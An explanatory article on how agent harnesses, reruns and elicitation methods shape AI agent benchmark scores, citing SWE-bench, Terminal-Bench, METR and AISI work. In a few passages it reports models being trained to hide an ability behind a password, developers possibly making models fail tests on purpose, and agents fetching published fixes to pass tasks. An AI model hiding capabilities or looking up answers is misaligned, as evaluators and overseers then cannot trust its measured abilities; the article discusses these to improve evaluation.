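# Agent harnesses and the reproducibility of AI agent evaluations

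## What a harness does and how it enters an agent's score

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act on a computer. The model itself only takes in and produces text. It can write "run the tests" but cannot run them, and it keeps no memory between requests. The surrounding program makes up for both limitations. It composes the text the model receives, carries out the commands the model requests, sends back the results and eventually ends the work. Engineers call this program a harness or a scaffold, interchangeably. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known harnesses for programming.

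Developers test agents on sets of tasks and often publish the result under the model's name alone. But Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that these tests evaluate "the harness and the model working together". A small task is enough to show what the harness does.

### One bug, followed through the loop

Suppose a Python project has a function, `parse_price`, that turns "£4.50" into a number. It should return nothing when the string is empty, but it crashes. A user reports the crash, and someone gives the report to an agent.

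The harness then repeats a cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's harness in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. It builds a prompt, queries the model, runs whatever command the model requests, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of single choices within that cycle, using an older harness they had built themselves. They first ran GPT-4 Turbo in it on 300 real bug reports and solved 18.0%. They then changed one part of the harness at a time and measured again.

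The harness begins by writing the first prompt. Codex includes general instructions, a description of every tool the model may request, a note on which folders it may write to, the user's standing instructions, and the name of the current folder. Some harnesses add today's date. The bug report comes last and may be the shortest item. Harnesses differ in how much working method the prompt prescribes. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) contrast a harness whose prompt has about 200 words and fixes only the answer format with another whose prompt has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a routine for planning and replanning. A model that receives the long prompt may reproduce the crash before touching the code because the prompt includes that instruction, and readers of a results table would then credit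 the model with the habit. When Yang and colleagues removed a worked demonstration from their prompt, the score fell from 18.0% to 16.3%.

The model replies with a sentence of reasoning and a request to search the project for `parse_price`. The harness has to find the request in this text. Some models return requests in a fixed structure that software can read directly. Others write them in a data format such as JSON and sometimes make small mistakes, such as a stray comma or a misplaced quotation mark. A strict harness rejects such a reply as a failed call, while a lenient one repairs it and runs the search. The same reply can therefore fail in one harness and succeed in another, as Zhu and colleagues observe. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a malformed reply in mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness, uses up a step but does not end the task, because the harness adds an error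 message to the conversation and continues the loop.

When a search finds a name in 200 places, the harness determines how much of the result the model sees. SWE-agent returns up to 50 results. If there are more, it returns none and suggests a narrower query. Yang and colleagues also tried an interface in which the model stepped through the matches one by one, as a person would in a text editor. The pass rate fell to 12.0%, below the 15.7% they got with no special search tool, because the model tended to go through every match and could use up its budget doing so. Showing too little or too much of a file also appeared to lower the pass rate, which was 18.0% with a 100-line window, 14.3% with a 30-line window, and 12.7% with the whole file.

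Since the model keeps no memory between steps, the harness resends the whole growing history at every step. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can process at once, so a harness has to decide what to drop during a long task. Codex replaces the history with a condensed version once it passes a set length. SWE-agent keeps the last five command outputs and shrinks each earlier one to a single line. With the full history left in, it solved 15.0%. mini-SWE-agent drops nothing. For the crash in `parse_price`, this choice could determine whether the model still has the original error message when it writes the fix, and whether that message is surrounded by pages of outdated file contents.

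SWE-agent runs each edit through a syntax checker, discards it if it would break the file, and returns the error to the model. Failed edits were common in a larger trial, where 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's attempts contained at least one. Without the checker, a badly indented line stays in the file, and the model may use its remaining steps fixing its own edit. The pass rate was 15.0% without the checker and 10.3% when the model had no editing command and could use only the shell.

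Finally, a harness needs a rule for when to stop. Codex stops when a reply contains no request for a tool. mini-SWE-agent stops when a command's output contains an agreed completion marker, or when the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. EvalScope, a testing toolkit that copies mini-SWE-agent's design, has the model print the marker followed by its changes to the code. If the model writes "I have found the cause. Should I treat blank spaces the same way?" before editing anything, the Codex rule ends the turn with the bug unfixed. A harness that waits for the marker would treat the question as a malformed reply and continue, quite possibly to a correct fix. A budget can also end a run before the model has finished. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when the money ran out.

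### Model, harness, environment, grader

Once the loop has ended, a separate program, the grader, decides whether the bug is fixed. In programming tasks it usually runs the project's tests. It checks the state of the files and ignores the model's account of them. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Graders can also be faulty. An audit of one benchmark found tasks that required a script but didn't specify its location, while the tests checked one particular place, so an agent could follow the instructions and fail.

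The environment consists of the files, the database, the network and the machine they run on. In the example, the project's 200 mentions of `parse_price` belong to the environment, and the rule that withholds them belongs to the harness. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the attempts and collects the grades. This software is separate from the agent's harness, although the two often ship together.

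*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model paired with a harness, and divides the harness into six parts. An observation interface turns raw output into something the model can use, and a context manager selects what goes into each prompt. A control loop handles retries and stopping. An action interface translates the model's replies into commands, a store keeps history and files, and a verification layer checks the work and enforces permissions and budgets. The parts overlap in practice (SWE-agent's syntax checker arguably belongs to both the action interface and the verification layer), but they are a fair list of where two harnesses can differ.

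Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express the same point as a formula in which a benchmark score, B(M, H), is a function of the model M and the harness H. A leaderboard that lists only M omits one of the two inputs. The size of H's effect is disputed. Zhang and colleagues cite one model whose score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% when only the harness changed, whereas Ewington-Pitsos (2026), in *ShellBench*, found a gap of only 2.3 points between the best and worst of five harnesses.

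### The two benchmarks behind most of the evidence

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The grader runs the project's tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible software environment), a set of tests and a reference solution.

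Terminal-Bench's tasks have changed between versions, so a score depends on the version used. Version 1.0 had 80 tasks, and Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists 89 for version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page, version 3.0 had 74 tasks, and the maintainers removed eight of them and revised 20 for version 4.0. The difficulty also changed, and in the results that Terminal-Bench published with version 3.0, the model Sonnet 5 solved 74.6% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 14.6% of those in version 3.0.

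The benchmark's maintainers treat the harness as part of the result. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page explains that scores belong to a combination of model and agent tool because the tool can affect performance. Terminal-Bench's example command for starting a test separately specifies the benchmark and its version, the service that hosts the environment, the harness, the model and the number of attempts, and changing any of these settings changes what the result describes.

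### Runs, reruns and flips

A configuration is one model in one harness, with fixed settings, on one set of tasks. In a run, the configuration attempts each task once, and the pass rate is the share it solves. A rerun repeats the run with nothing deliberately changed. A flip occurs when a task passes in one run and fails in another.

Flips are common even when the pass rate barely moves, since newly failed tasks can offset newly passed ones. If an agent passes a task with probability *p* on any attempt, two independent runs disagree on that task with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, 18% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 50% for one it solves half the time. A benchmark with many tasks at the edge of an agent's ability will therefore have many flips.

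Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much pass rates on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs of the same configuration. They combined three models, two harnesses and two sampling settings into twelve configurations and ran each ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the configuration. If a developer runs an old and a new version once each and the new one scores three points higher, the difference may therefore be random variation.

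Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the overall score does. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved about 37% of the tasks, or about 187 out of 500, on some attempts and failed them on others. For Devstral-2, a stronger model in a different harness, the figure was 27%.

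An identical setup can give different results from run to run, partly by design. A model produces text in small units called tokens and usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how far the pick may stray from the likeliest. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the top candidate. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on how the hardware splits the calculation and which other requests it processes at the same time, so two nearly equal candidates can change places. Bjarnason and colleagues saw one configuration's score range from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs at temperature 0. In one harness, the setting also cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore weaken the agent and still get varying scores.

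The loop then magnifies any difference between runs. One changed word can lead to a different search, which returns different files and leads to a different fix. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text. The environment can add variation too, when commands finish early or late, or time out.

### Where the idea came from

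Programmers had already connected models to a plain command line before 2024, when Yang and colleagues proposed that a model is a new kind of computer user that needs an interface built for it, much as people need editors and menus. They called such an interface an agent-computer interface. Guo and colleagues credit the work as the first empirical demonstration that interface design matters when the model is held fixed.

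The usually cited gain of 10.7 points for SWE-agent over the plain shell compares SWE-agent with a worked demonstration in its prompt to a shell agent without one. When both had a demonstration, SWE-agent scored 18.0% and the shell agent 11.0%, a gap of 7.0 points. When neither had one, the gap was about 9 points. These are still large effects for software that left the model unchanged. The smaller differences deserve more caution because three points on 300 tasks is nine tasks, and reruns alone can produce a gap of that size.

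The team behind the original interface says much of it has since become unnecessary. A year after the original, the team built mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of code and uses the shell as its only tool. Its project page, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, reports a score of more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified and attributes the reduced need for a special interface to more capable models. The team now recommends mini-SWE-agent by default and keeps the old harness for people who want to experiment with tools and ways of trimming the history.

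## Three views of what an agent score should measure

When an evaluator runs several models in several harnesses, the scores B(M, H) form a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each harness. A leaderboard usually reports one number per model. Evaluators disagree about which number to take from the grid, mostly because they want it for different purposes.

Some evaluators want to know which model is better, so they run every model in a single harness, H*, and compare the scores B(M, H*). Others score each pairing of a model with a harness, since people install and pay for the two together. A third group, many of whom work on safety, want to know what somebody could get a model to do, so they report the maximum of B(M, H) over all the harnesses they can find or build.

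The table below contains invented scores for three models. The shared harness is plain, while the research harness makes many attempts at each task and picks the most promising one, which makes it very expensive to run.

| Tasks solved (%), invented | Shared harness | Own developer's product | Research harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Model Y | 55 | 70 | 68 |
| Model Z | 50 | 60 | 78 |

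Model X scores highest in the shared harness. A programmer choosing between the three products should take Model Y, which gains 15 points from its developer's harness. An evaluator worried about misuse should worry most about Model Z, which comes last in both the shared harness and the developers' harnesses but solves 78% of the tasks for anyone who can afford the research harness. All three readings of the grid are correct, and they become misleading only when someone shortens one of them to "this is the best model".

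This conflict already appears in published scores. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran models in Terminus-2, a harness whose only tool is the command line. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 50.5%. Their developers had reported the opposite order, with 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. The harness accounts for part of the reversal, since GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7% when CAIS ran it in OpenAI's Codex. But CAIS was trying to reproduce OpenAI's figure with that run and fell 3.0 points short, so something besides the choice of harness probably differed too, unless the gap was chance. Taking each model's highest score here would put GPT-5.4 first by one point, or about seven tasks.

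### One harness for every model

When two models are tested in different harnesses, their scores alone can't show whether a gap comes from the models, the harnesses or both. Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem and argue in detail for solving it by holding everything except the model constant. Their main analogy is the wind tunnel. Engineers compare two wings in a tunnel, rather than on different aircraft, because it keeps the density, temperature and speed of the air the same so that only the wing varies. The tunnel doesn't need to reproduce real flight. Graphics card testing follows the same principle. A card needs a motherboard, a processor and driver software to run anything, so testers put every card in the same kind of machine rather than comparing scores across machines.

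Zhu and colleagues would let each benchmark keep its own content, such as the persona in the prompt and the tools that a customer-service test needs. They would standardize how the harness calls the model, stores the history, describes the tools and parses the replies. Every model would use the same harness, which doesn't have to be the best one available. They suggest smolagents, an existing general-purpose harness. They also want numbered versions of the whole specification, with no direct comparison between scores from different versions.

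A December 2025 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives practical advice on choosing a harness, though its views are not necessarily the organisation's. It reports that switching the harness alone changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The essay argues that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent "is usually enough" for comparing models. It also argues that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

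Some arithmetic shows why tuning spoils the comparison. Let g(X) be the points that Model X gains when it moves from H* to a harness tuned for it, and g(Y) the same for Model Y. Then:

tuned gap between X and Y = [B(X, H*) − B(Y, H*)] + g(X) − g(Y)

If each developer's product in the invented table counts as the tuned harness, Model X goes from 7 points ahead to 6 behind, because 7 + 2 − 15 = −6. The gain g depends partly on the model and partly on the engineers' skill and how many weeks they spent on the harness. A reader who has only the two tuned scores can't separate these causes.

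The second problem with hill-climbing is luck. Engineers who measure every change on the tasks they will later report will keep some changes that only coincided with a good run. Given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs, an evaluator who tried ten equally good versions of a harness and reported the best result would gain roughly one to three points without improving anything. A model whose harness went through more versions would gain more.

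One could instead run every model in a popular product such as Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues object that vendors optimise such products for their own models by adjusting the prompts and tools, and often by training the model itself. The score of a competitor's model then measures how well it copes with a harness designed for a different model. This is a good reason not to use one company's product as the common standard, but it doesn't establish that a neutral alternative exists. Any harness could favour some models over others, because a model may have been trained on one particular format for editing files.

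Keeping a shared harness fixed also takes more than keeping its name. The abstract of *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a test of all models "under a unified scaffold", with GPT-5 in first place at 23.3%. Scale Labs identifies the harness as SWE-agent and puts Claude Opus 4.1 just behind at 23.1%. On a later leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, every row still pairs SWE-agent with a model, but GPT-5 now stands at 36.3%, at high reasoning effort, with up to 250 turns and no limit on cost. The two scores for GPT-5 differ by 13 points under the same harness name. Since then the name has changed as well for some entries. According to Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents, the top three rows of Scale's public board in September 2026 came from mini-SWE-agent, so a reader who compares them with the SWE-agent rows is back to comparing pairs. (The benchmark itself has also lost some standing. OpenAI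 audited its public tasks and withdrew its recommendation, as Hanks, in *SWE-bench Pro*, reports.)

Epoch AI's own test, described on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, comes closer to what Zhu and colleagues have in mind. The harness is a simple loop with three tools: a shell, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style. Epoch AI chose the last two because they are associated with the two leading programming interfaces for coding models. In February 2026 it upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It then gave the benchmark a new version number, re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default graph. The scores on that graph are comparable with each other, but the same models would all have scored lower on the previous version.

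Zhu and colleagues accept that a controlled test is less realistic than real use. They compare it to a written exam and add that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. The CAIS results give some reason to doubt this. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models CAIS tested, solved 37.4% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, the harness OpenAI offers its customers. A controlled test that gives a model a score nearly 15 points lower can still rank models usefully, but a low score is weak evidence of what the model will do elsewhere. The Epoch AI essay makes a similar concession when it recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of what agents can do.

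### The pair as the thing to score

Zhang and colleagues make the theoretical case for scoring pairs, in the language of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots.

1. At step *t* an agent has a state, s, which comprises the full context window and any stored memory.
2. The harness turns the state into a prompt, c(s). The model sees c(s) and never s itself, and it picks its next action from a probability distribution that depends only on c(s).
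3. The environment responds to the action. The harness filters the response and uses it to produce the next state.
4. The model keeps nothing between steps. It can therefore use an earlier observation only if the harness includes it in the next c(s), and it can react to a failed command only if the harness passes the failure on.
5. So memory, recovery from errors and coherence over a long task are properties of the harness. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't make up for feedback that never arrives.

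In the `parse_price` example, once the harness has dropped the original error message from the prompt, greater intelligence won't put it back.

Zhang and colleagues define three quantities through which a harness is supposed to affect long tasks. A run is stable if V(s), the distance between the current state and the states consistent with the goal, is not expected to grow from one step to the next (E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ)). Context drift is a statistical divergence between the contents of the context window and the material the task started with. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a corrective message reaching the model.

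The first four steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The fifth claims more than they support, because the model's actions also shape the state. A model that has lost the error message can run `parse_price("")` again to get a new one, or reopen a file where it saved the message earlier. Zhang and colleagues' own definition of stability also depends on the model. The next state depends on the action the model chooses, so the expected change in V is an average over the model's choices. If the harness displays three failing tests, and one model repairs its edit while another submits it anyway, the same harness produces one stable run and one unstable run. Of the three quantities, control lag comes closest to being a property of the harness alone. Zhang and colleagues propose ways to measure all three, but did not measure them in their own experiment.

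They also reject the idea that better models will make harnesses unimportant. They note that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than simply removing them, as its models improved. The SWE-agent team's switch to mini-SWE-agent suggests the opposite. Both trends may be real, since a product can accumulate code for managing permissions, speed and cost long after the model can fix a bug without it.

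The surviving part of the argument is still enough to support the pair view, though logic alone can't determine how much of a score to credit to the model and how much to the harness. Zhang and colleagues predict that the harness will often matter at least as much as the model on long tasks, when the models are of similar strength, and it mattered more in their three-by-three experiment.

There is also a simpler, practical reason to score the model and harness together. A company that buys a coding agent pays for its tokens, waits for its replies and assigns people to supervise it, and all of this depends on both components. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found up to a fortyfold difference between harnesses in tokens consumed per solved task, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. Two products with similar leaderboard scores can therefore have very different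 token bills. The study concludes that a model's name alone is not enough for a comparison. Some leaderboards identify both components, including Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists a harness and a primary model for each entry on its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page.

Zhang and colleagues agree that separating the model from the harness is artificial in deployment, where agents are always pairs of the two. Someone who deploys an agent should optimise the whole pair and can benefit from a gain in either half. But many people read leaderboards to choose a model, fund a laboratory or judge the progress of the field, and they need to know what the model contributed. The same essay holds that only the pair's score is well defined as it stands, so its position is less purely a defence of pairs than the control-loop argument suggests. A claim about the model needs an experiment designed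 to support it.

They accept two such designs. In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same specified harness, and the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. In a factorial design, at least two models each run in at least two harnesses, so that an evaluator can estimate the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction, which is the part of the score that depends on the particular combination. In either case, they want evaluators to disclose the harness in detail. Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't require agreeing with them about how large the harness effect is. Someone who thinks the effect is trivial also needs the disclosure to show it.

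The drawback of scoring pairs is the amount of testing. Running ten models in five harnesses five times each takes 250 runs of the benchmark, and the results start to go out of date with the next update to any of the fifteen components. A buyer choosing between two products can accept this, but pair scores are much less convenient for judging whether models have improved over the past two years, because the harnesses people use will have changed too.

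### The strongest harness anyone can find

For people who test models for dangerous abilities, the main risk is underestimating them. If a model can break into a company's network in a good harness but fails in the evaluator's weak one, the evaluator will report that the danger is low, and someone with a better harness may later show otherwise. Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out as much as a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, gives examples such as better prompts, access to tools, a more capable harness, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. According to AISI, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

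*The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases in which people drew previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. To test elicitation methods, the experimenters trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt included a password. They therefore knew the ability was there and could check whether a method found it without the password.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines that were an early attempt to turn elicitation into a procedure. They aim for a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work after training. METR gave three reasons for not testing the model as it comes. A thief, a laboratory employee or anyone who downloads an open model might modify it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of. And a developer might have adjusted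 the model to fail the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

METR's evaluators first work on a small development set of tasks, using the best harness they have, and sort the failures they see:

- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. Examples are a harness bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or a model that stops to wait for approval when no human is present. The evaluators fix these wherever they appear, even in the final test. (METR's examples include a model that doesn't know the current date, which a line in the prompt can correct.)
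- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluators try to reduce them on the development set, but they count against the model in the final test.
- Tradeoffs are failures for which a fix on one kind of task may cause harm on another. A model that checks every step with great care may run out of tokens, and telling it to hurry may make it careless elsewhere. The evaluators may treat these like spurious failures, or work on them in advance and then accept what remains.

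They then run the agent on a separate test set. If it does far better on the development set, they may have fitted the harness to those tasks. This split addresses the problem of luck in hill-climbing, because gains that came from chance on the development tasks should mostly vanish on new ones. It doesn't address the other problem, that the final score depends on how hard the evaluators worked. Two models may still score differently because evaluators put more effort into one of them. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

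Evaluators cannot find the maximum of B(M, H) over all harnesses, since nobody can try every program that could surround a model, but they can estimate the maximum over the harnesses that somebody could build with a given amount of skill, time and money. AISI applies this idea when it varies elicitation to represent different malicious actors, who may lack the expertise to check a model's output or the computing power to run many copies at once. One model can then have several maxima, with a lower one for an amateur than for a well-funded group.

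METR still searches for a suitable harness, though on a modest scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For each new model, evaluators use a development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. The options include Claude Code, Codex and METR's own ReAct and Triframe. Evaluators then run each test-set task six times. The models on METR's graph have therefore not all run in the same harness.

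METR (2026) found no clear advantage for the commercial products that the Epoch AI essay recommends for measuring frontier capability. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals to choose which one to carry out. METR then resampled the results at random many times to gauge the uncertainty. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so it may well be worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

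METR thinks this is because companies build these products for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, even though there was no user. METR admits that its adapted versions of the products were rough, and its tasks differ from everyday programming. Still, the harness most people use may not be the one that works best when a model works alone. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so the best harness may also differ between models.

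AISI now uses a fixed setup to compare results across models and over time, and searches for higher performance for another purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave models a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

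Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of that limit. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. A low limit lowers scores most on the longest tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. This is a problem for the fixed-harness view, because AISI had held its setup constant to measure progress fairly, and its choice of token limit changed how fast progress appeared to be. AISI now tests at several budgets, including very large ones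 for the hardest tasks, and reports the results as a curve.

A large token budget also helps little unless the harness can manage a long history. When AISI gave agents 50 million tokens in earlier cyber tests, it added a tool that condensed the history so that more of it would fit into the context window. Extra tokens don't help on every task, either. On a health benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because agents can't check medical advice the way they can check code by running it.

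AI labs know the most about how to elicit their own models' capabilities, and outside evaluators depend partly on what the labs disclose. When METR assessed the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its own tests and on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation, among other things. The arrangement has since expanded. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about those models' capabilities.

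Developers follow no single convention when they publish scores for customers. According to the commentator msukhareva, the Chinese developer Moonshot reported 88.3% for its model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, and compared the result with the best score each rival had achieved in any harness. This may well be generous to the rivals, but it compares a score from one harness with maximums across harnesses. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3 in its own harness, it got 85.0%.

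The search for the strongest harness has no natural end. Although a high score proves that a model can do something, a low score may mean only that the evaluators stopped too soon. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, a declaration that depends on the evaluators' knowledge as well as the model's ability. An evaluator who simply kept the highest-scoring harness might also end up with the one that made cheating easiest. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted shell access could look up the correct fix in a repository's later history or download it from the internet, and it had to block both routes. METR has people and software check for such runs before it publishes a result.

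### The facts on which the choice depends

Experiments can test the assumptions about agent behavior that each view relies on, but they can't settle whether an evaluator should care more about comparing models, buying a product or preventing a disaster.

- Is the effect of a harness swap larger than the difference between reruns? If it isn't, the columns of the grid are the same apart from noise, and an evaluator can pick whichever harness is cheapest.
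- Do models keep their order from one harness to another? Suppose a score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness and an interaction. A harness that adds ten points to every model leaves the ranking alone, however large the effect looks. Only the interaction can reorder the models, and a fixed-harness ranking carries over to other harnesses as long as the interaction is small compared with the gaps between models.
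- Does any harness treat all models alike? A shared harness can be perfectly constant and still suit one company's models better, and in that case the locked-harness design gives a precise answer to a slightly unfair question.
- How much do results depend on text that nobody chose? If today's date or the name of a folder can move a score, two evaluators who install the same harness may not be running the same H.
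- Does the environment contain the answer? If it does, a better harness may only be better at finding it, and the maximum score overstates the model's ability.
- Does an agent's behaviour carry over to another harness? Safety researchers often want to know whether a model will deceive its users or sabotage its task, and one worrying run in one harness may reveal a lasting tendency of the model or a peculiarity of that prompt.

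## Whether changing the harness matters more than running again

Identical runs of one configuration can differ by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and some published gaps between harnesses are more than four times that size. In the most careful comparison of popular coding harnesses, however, swapping one for another usually changed results about as much as running the same one again. Both findings are fairly well supported, and they differ largely because they concern different harnesses.

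### The largest gaps

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses with each of eight models on 106 tasks from office work, data analysis, programming and similar jobs. Averaged over the models, the NanoBot harness scored 76.2 and OpenClaw scored 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Each score is the completeness of the work multiplied by a rating of how the agent went about it, which another model assigns after reading a record of the run. The rating isn't the main reason for the gap, since completeness alone averaged 81.6 for NanoBot and 60.0 for OpenClaw.

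*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 350 real GitHub issues in eight programming languages and grades their solutions as SWE-bench does. In the first version of the study, the best and worst of five harnesses running the same model, Qwen 3.6-flash, scored 27.4 points apart. When the same five harnesses ran GLM 5.1, the gap was 12.5 points.

Changing the harness can matter far more than running again, at least for some models and some pairs of harnesses. The clearest case comes from the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, although they were studying something else. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a research harness with more features. Its worst run in nano-agent scored more than 24 points higher than its best run in R2E-Gym. But DeepSWE-preview, at its recommended temperature,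 averaged only 3 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent.

Most other comparisons ran each combination of model and harness once, so luck may explain some of the differences they found. The effect of luck depends on the number of tasks. Suppose two runs disagree on a share *f* of *n* tasks, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The difference between their pass rates then has a standard deviation of √(*f*/*n*). If they disagree on 13% of tasks, the standard deviation is 5.4 points for 45 tasks and 1.9 points for 350. Luck alone will quite often produce a difference of one or even two standard deviations, so a gap of 8 points on 50 tasks is weak evidence, but luck can't explain 27.4 points on 350 tasks. Zheng and colleagues have since run every combination three times, with seven harnesses and a third model, and their largest gap is still 24.3 points.

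A more serious doubt concerns how experimenters connect a harness to a benchmark. SWE-bench grades a patch, a piece of text that lists the lines to remove and add. A general-purpose assistant such as OpenClaw doesn't normally hand one over, so somebody has to write an adapter. Zheng and colleagues tried two adapters with OpenClaw and GLM 5.1. The minimal one asked the model to type out the patch in its final answer, where a wrong line number or a missing line break can make the whole patch unusable. The full one let the model edit the files and then computed the patch from the changes. The pass rate was 19.1% with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. (The adapters differed in some smaller ways too, and the figures in the three-run version are 19.3% and 71.2%.)

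Every harness in the main comparison had a full adapter, so this 54-point difference is not part of the 27.4. But it shows how much the adapter can affect a score. A less obvious fault in one adapter could lower a score by 10 or 20 points, and a reader would mistake it for a weakness of the harness.

Some of the differences in Claw-SWE-Bench look stable. In the three-run version, Hermes Agent had the highest pass rate with all three models and GenericAgent had the lowest. GenericAgent also accounts for much of the spread. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pass rates across the seven harnesses range from 71.5% to 81.7%, but the lowest is 76.1% without GenericAgent and a harness derived from it.

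NanoBot's 24-point lead over OpenClaw in Harness-Bench became a deficit of about 6 points within months, in a later version of the benchmark. That version has 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses, again with one run per combination. Averaged over the ten models, its published results for the 274 general tasks put NanoBot last, at about 60, and OpenClaw at about 66, close to most of the others. The tasks, scoring, models and harness releases had all changed, so it is impossible to say what reversed the order. But because it reversed so quickly, a buyer can learn very little about either harness from the gap.

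### The rerun as a yardstick

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of swapping harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same setup. They ran three harnesses that programmers commonly use, each with several models, and then reran most of the combinations unchanged. Their first round covered five models, and the current version covers seven, from small open models to Claude Opus 5.5.

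Claude Code and OpenCode differ from mini-SWE-agent in having tools for reading, searching and editing files, sending long system prompts, and condensing the history as it grows. Liu and Han kept most of the developers' default settings but limited all three harnesses to 300 steps. They also cut off internet access, because many agents in earlier runs had fetched the published fixes.

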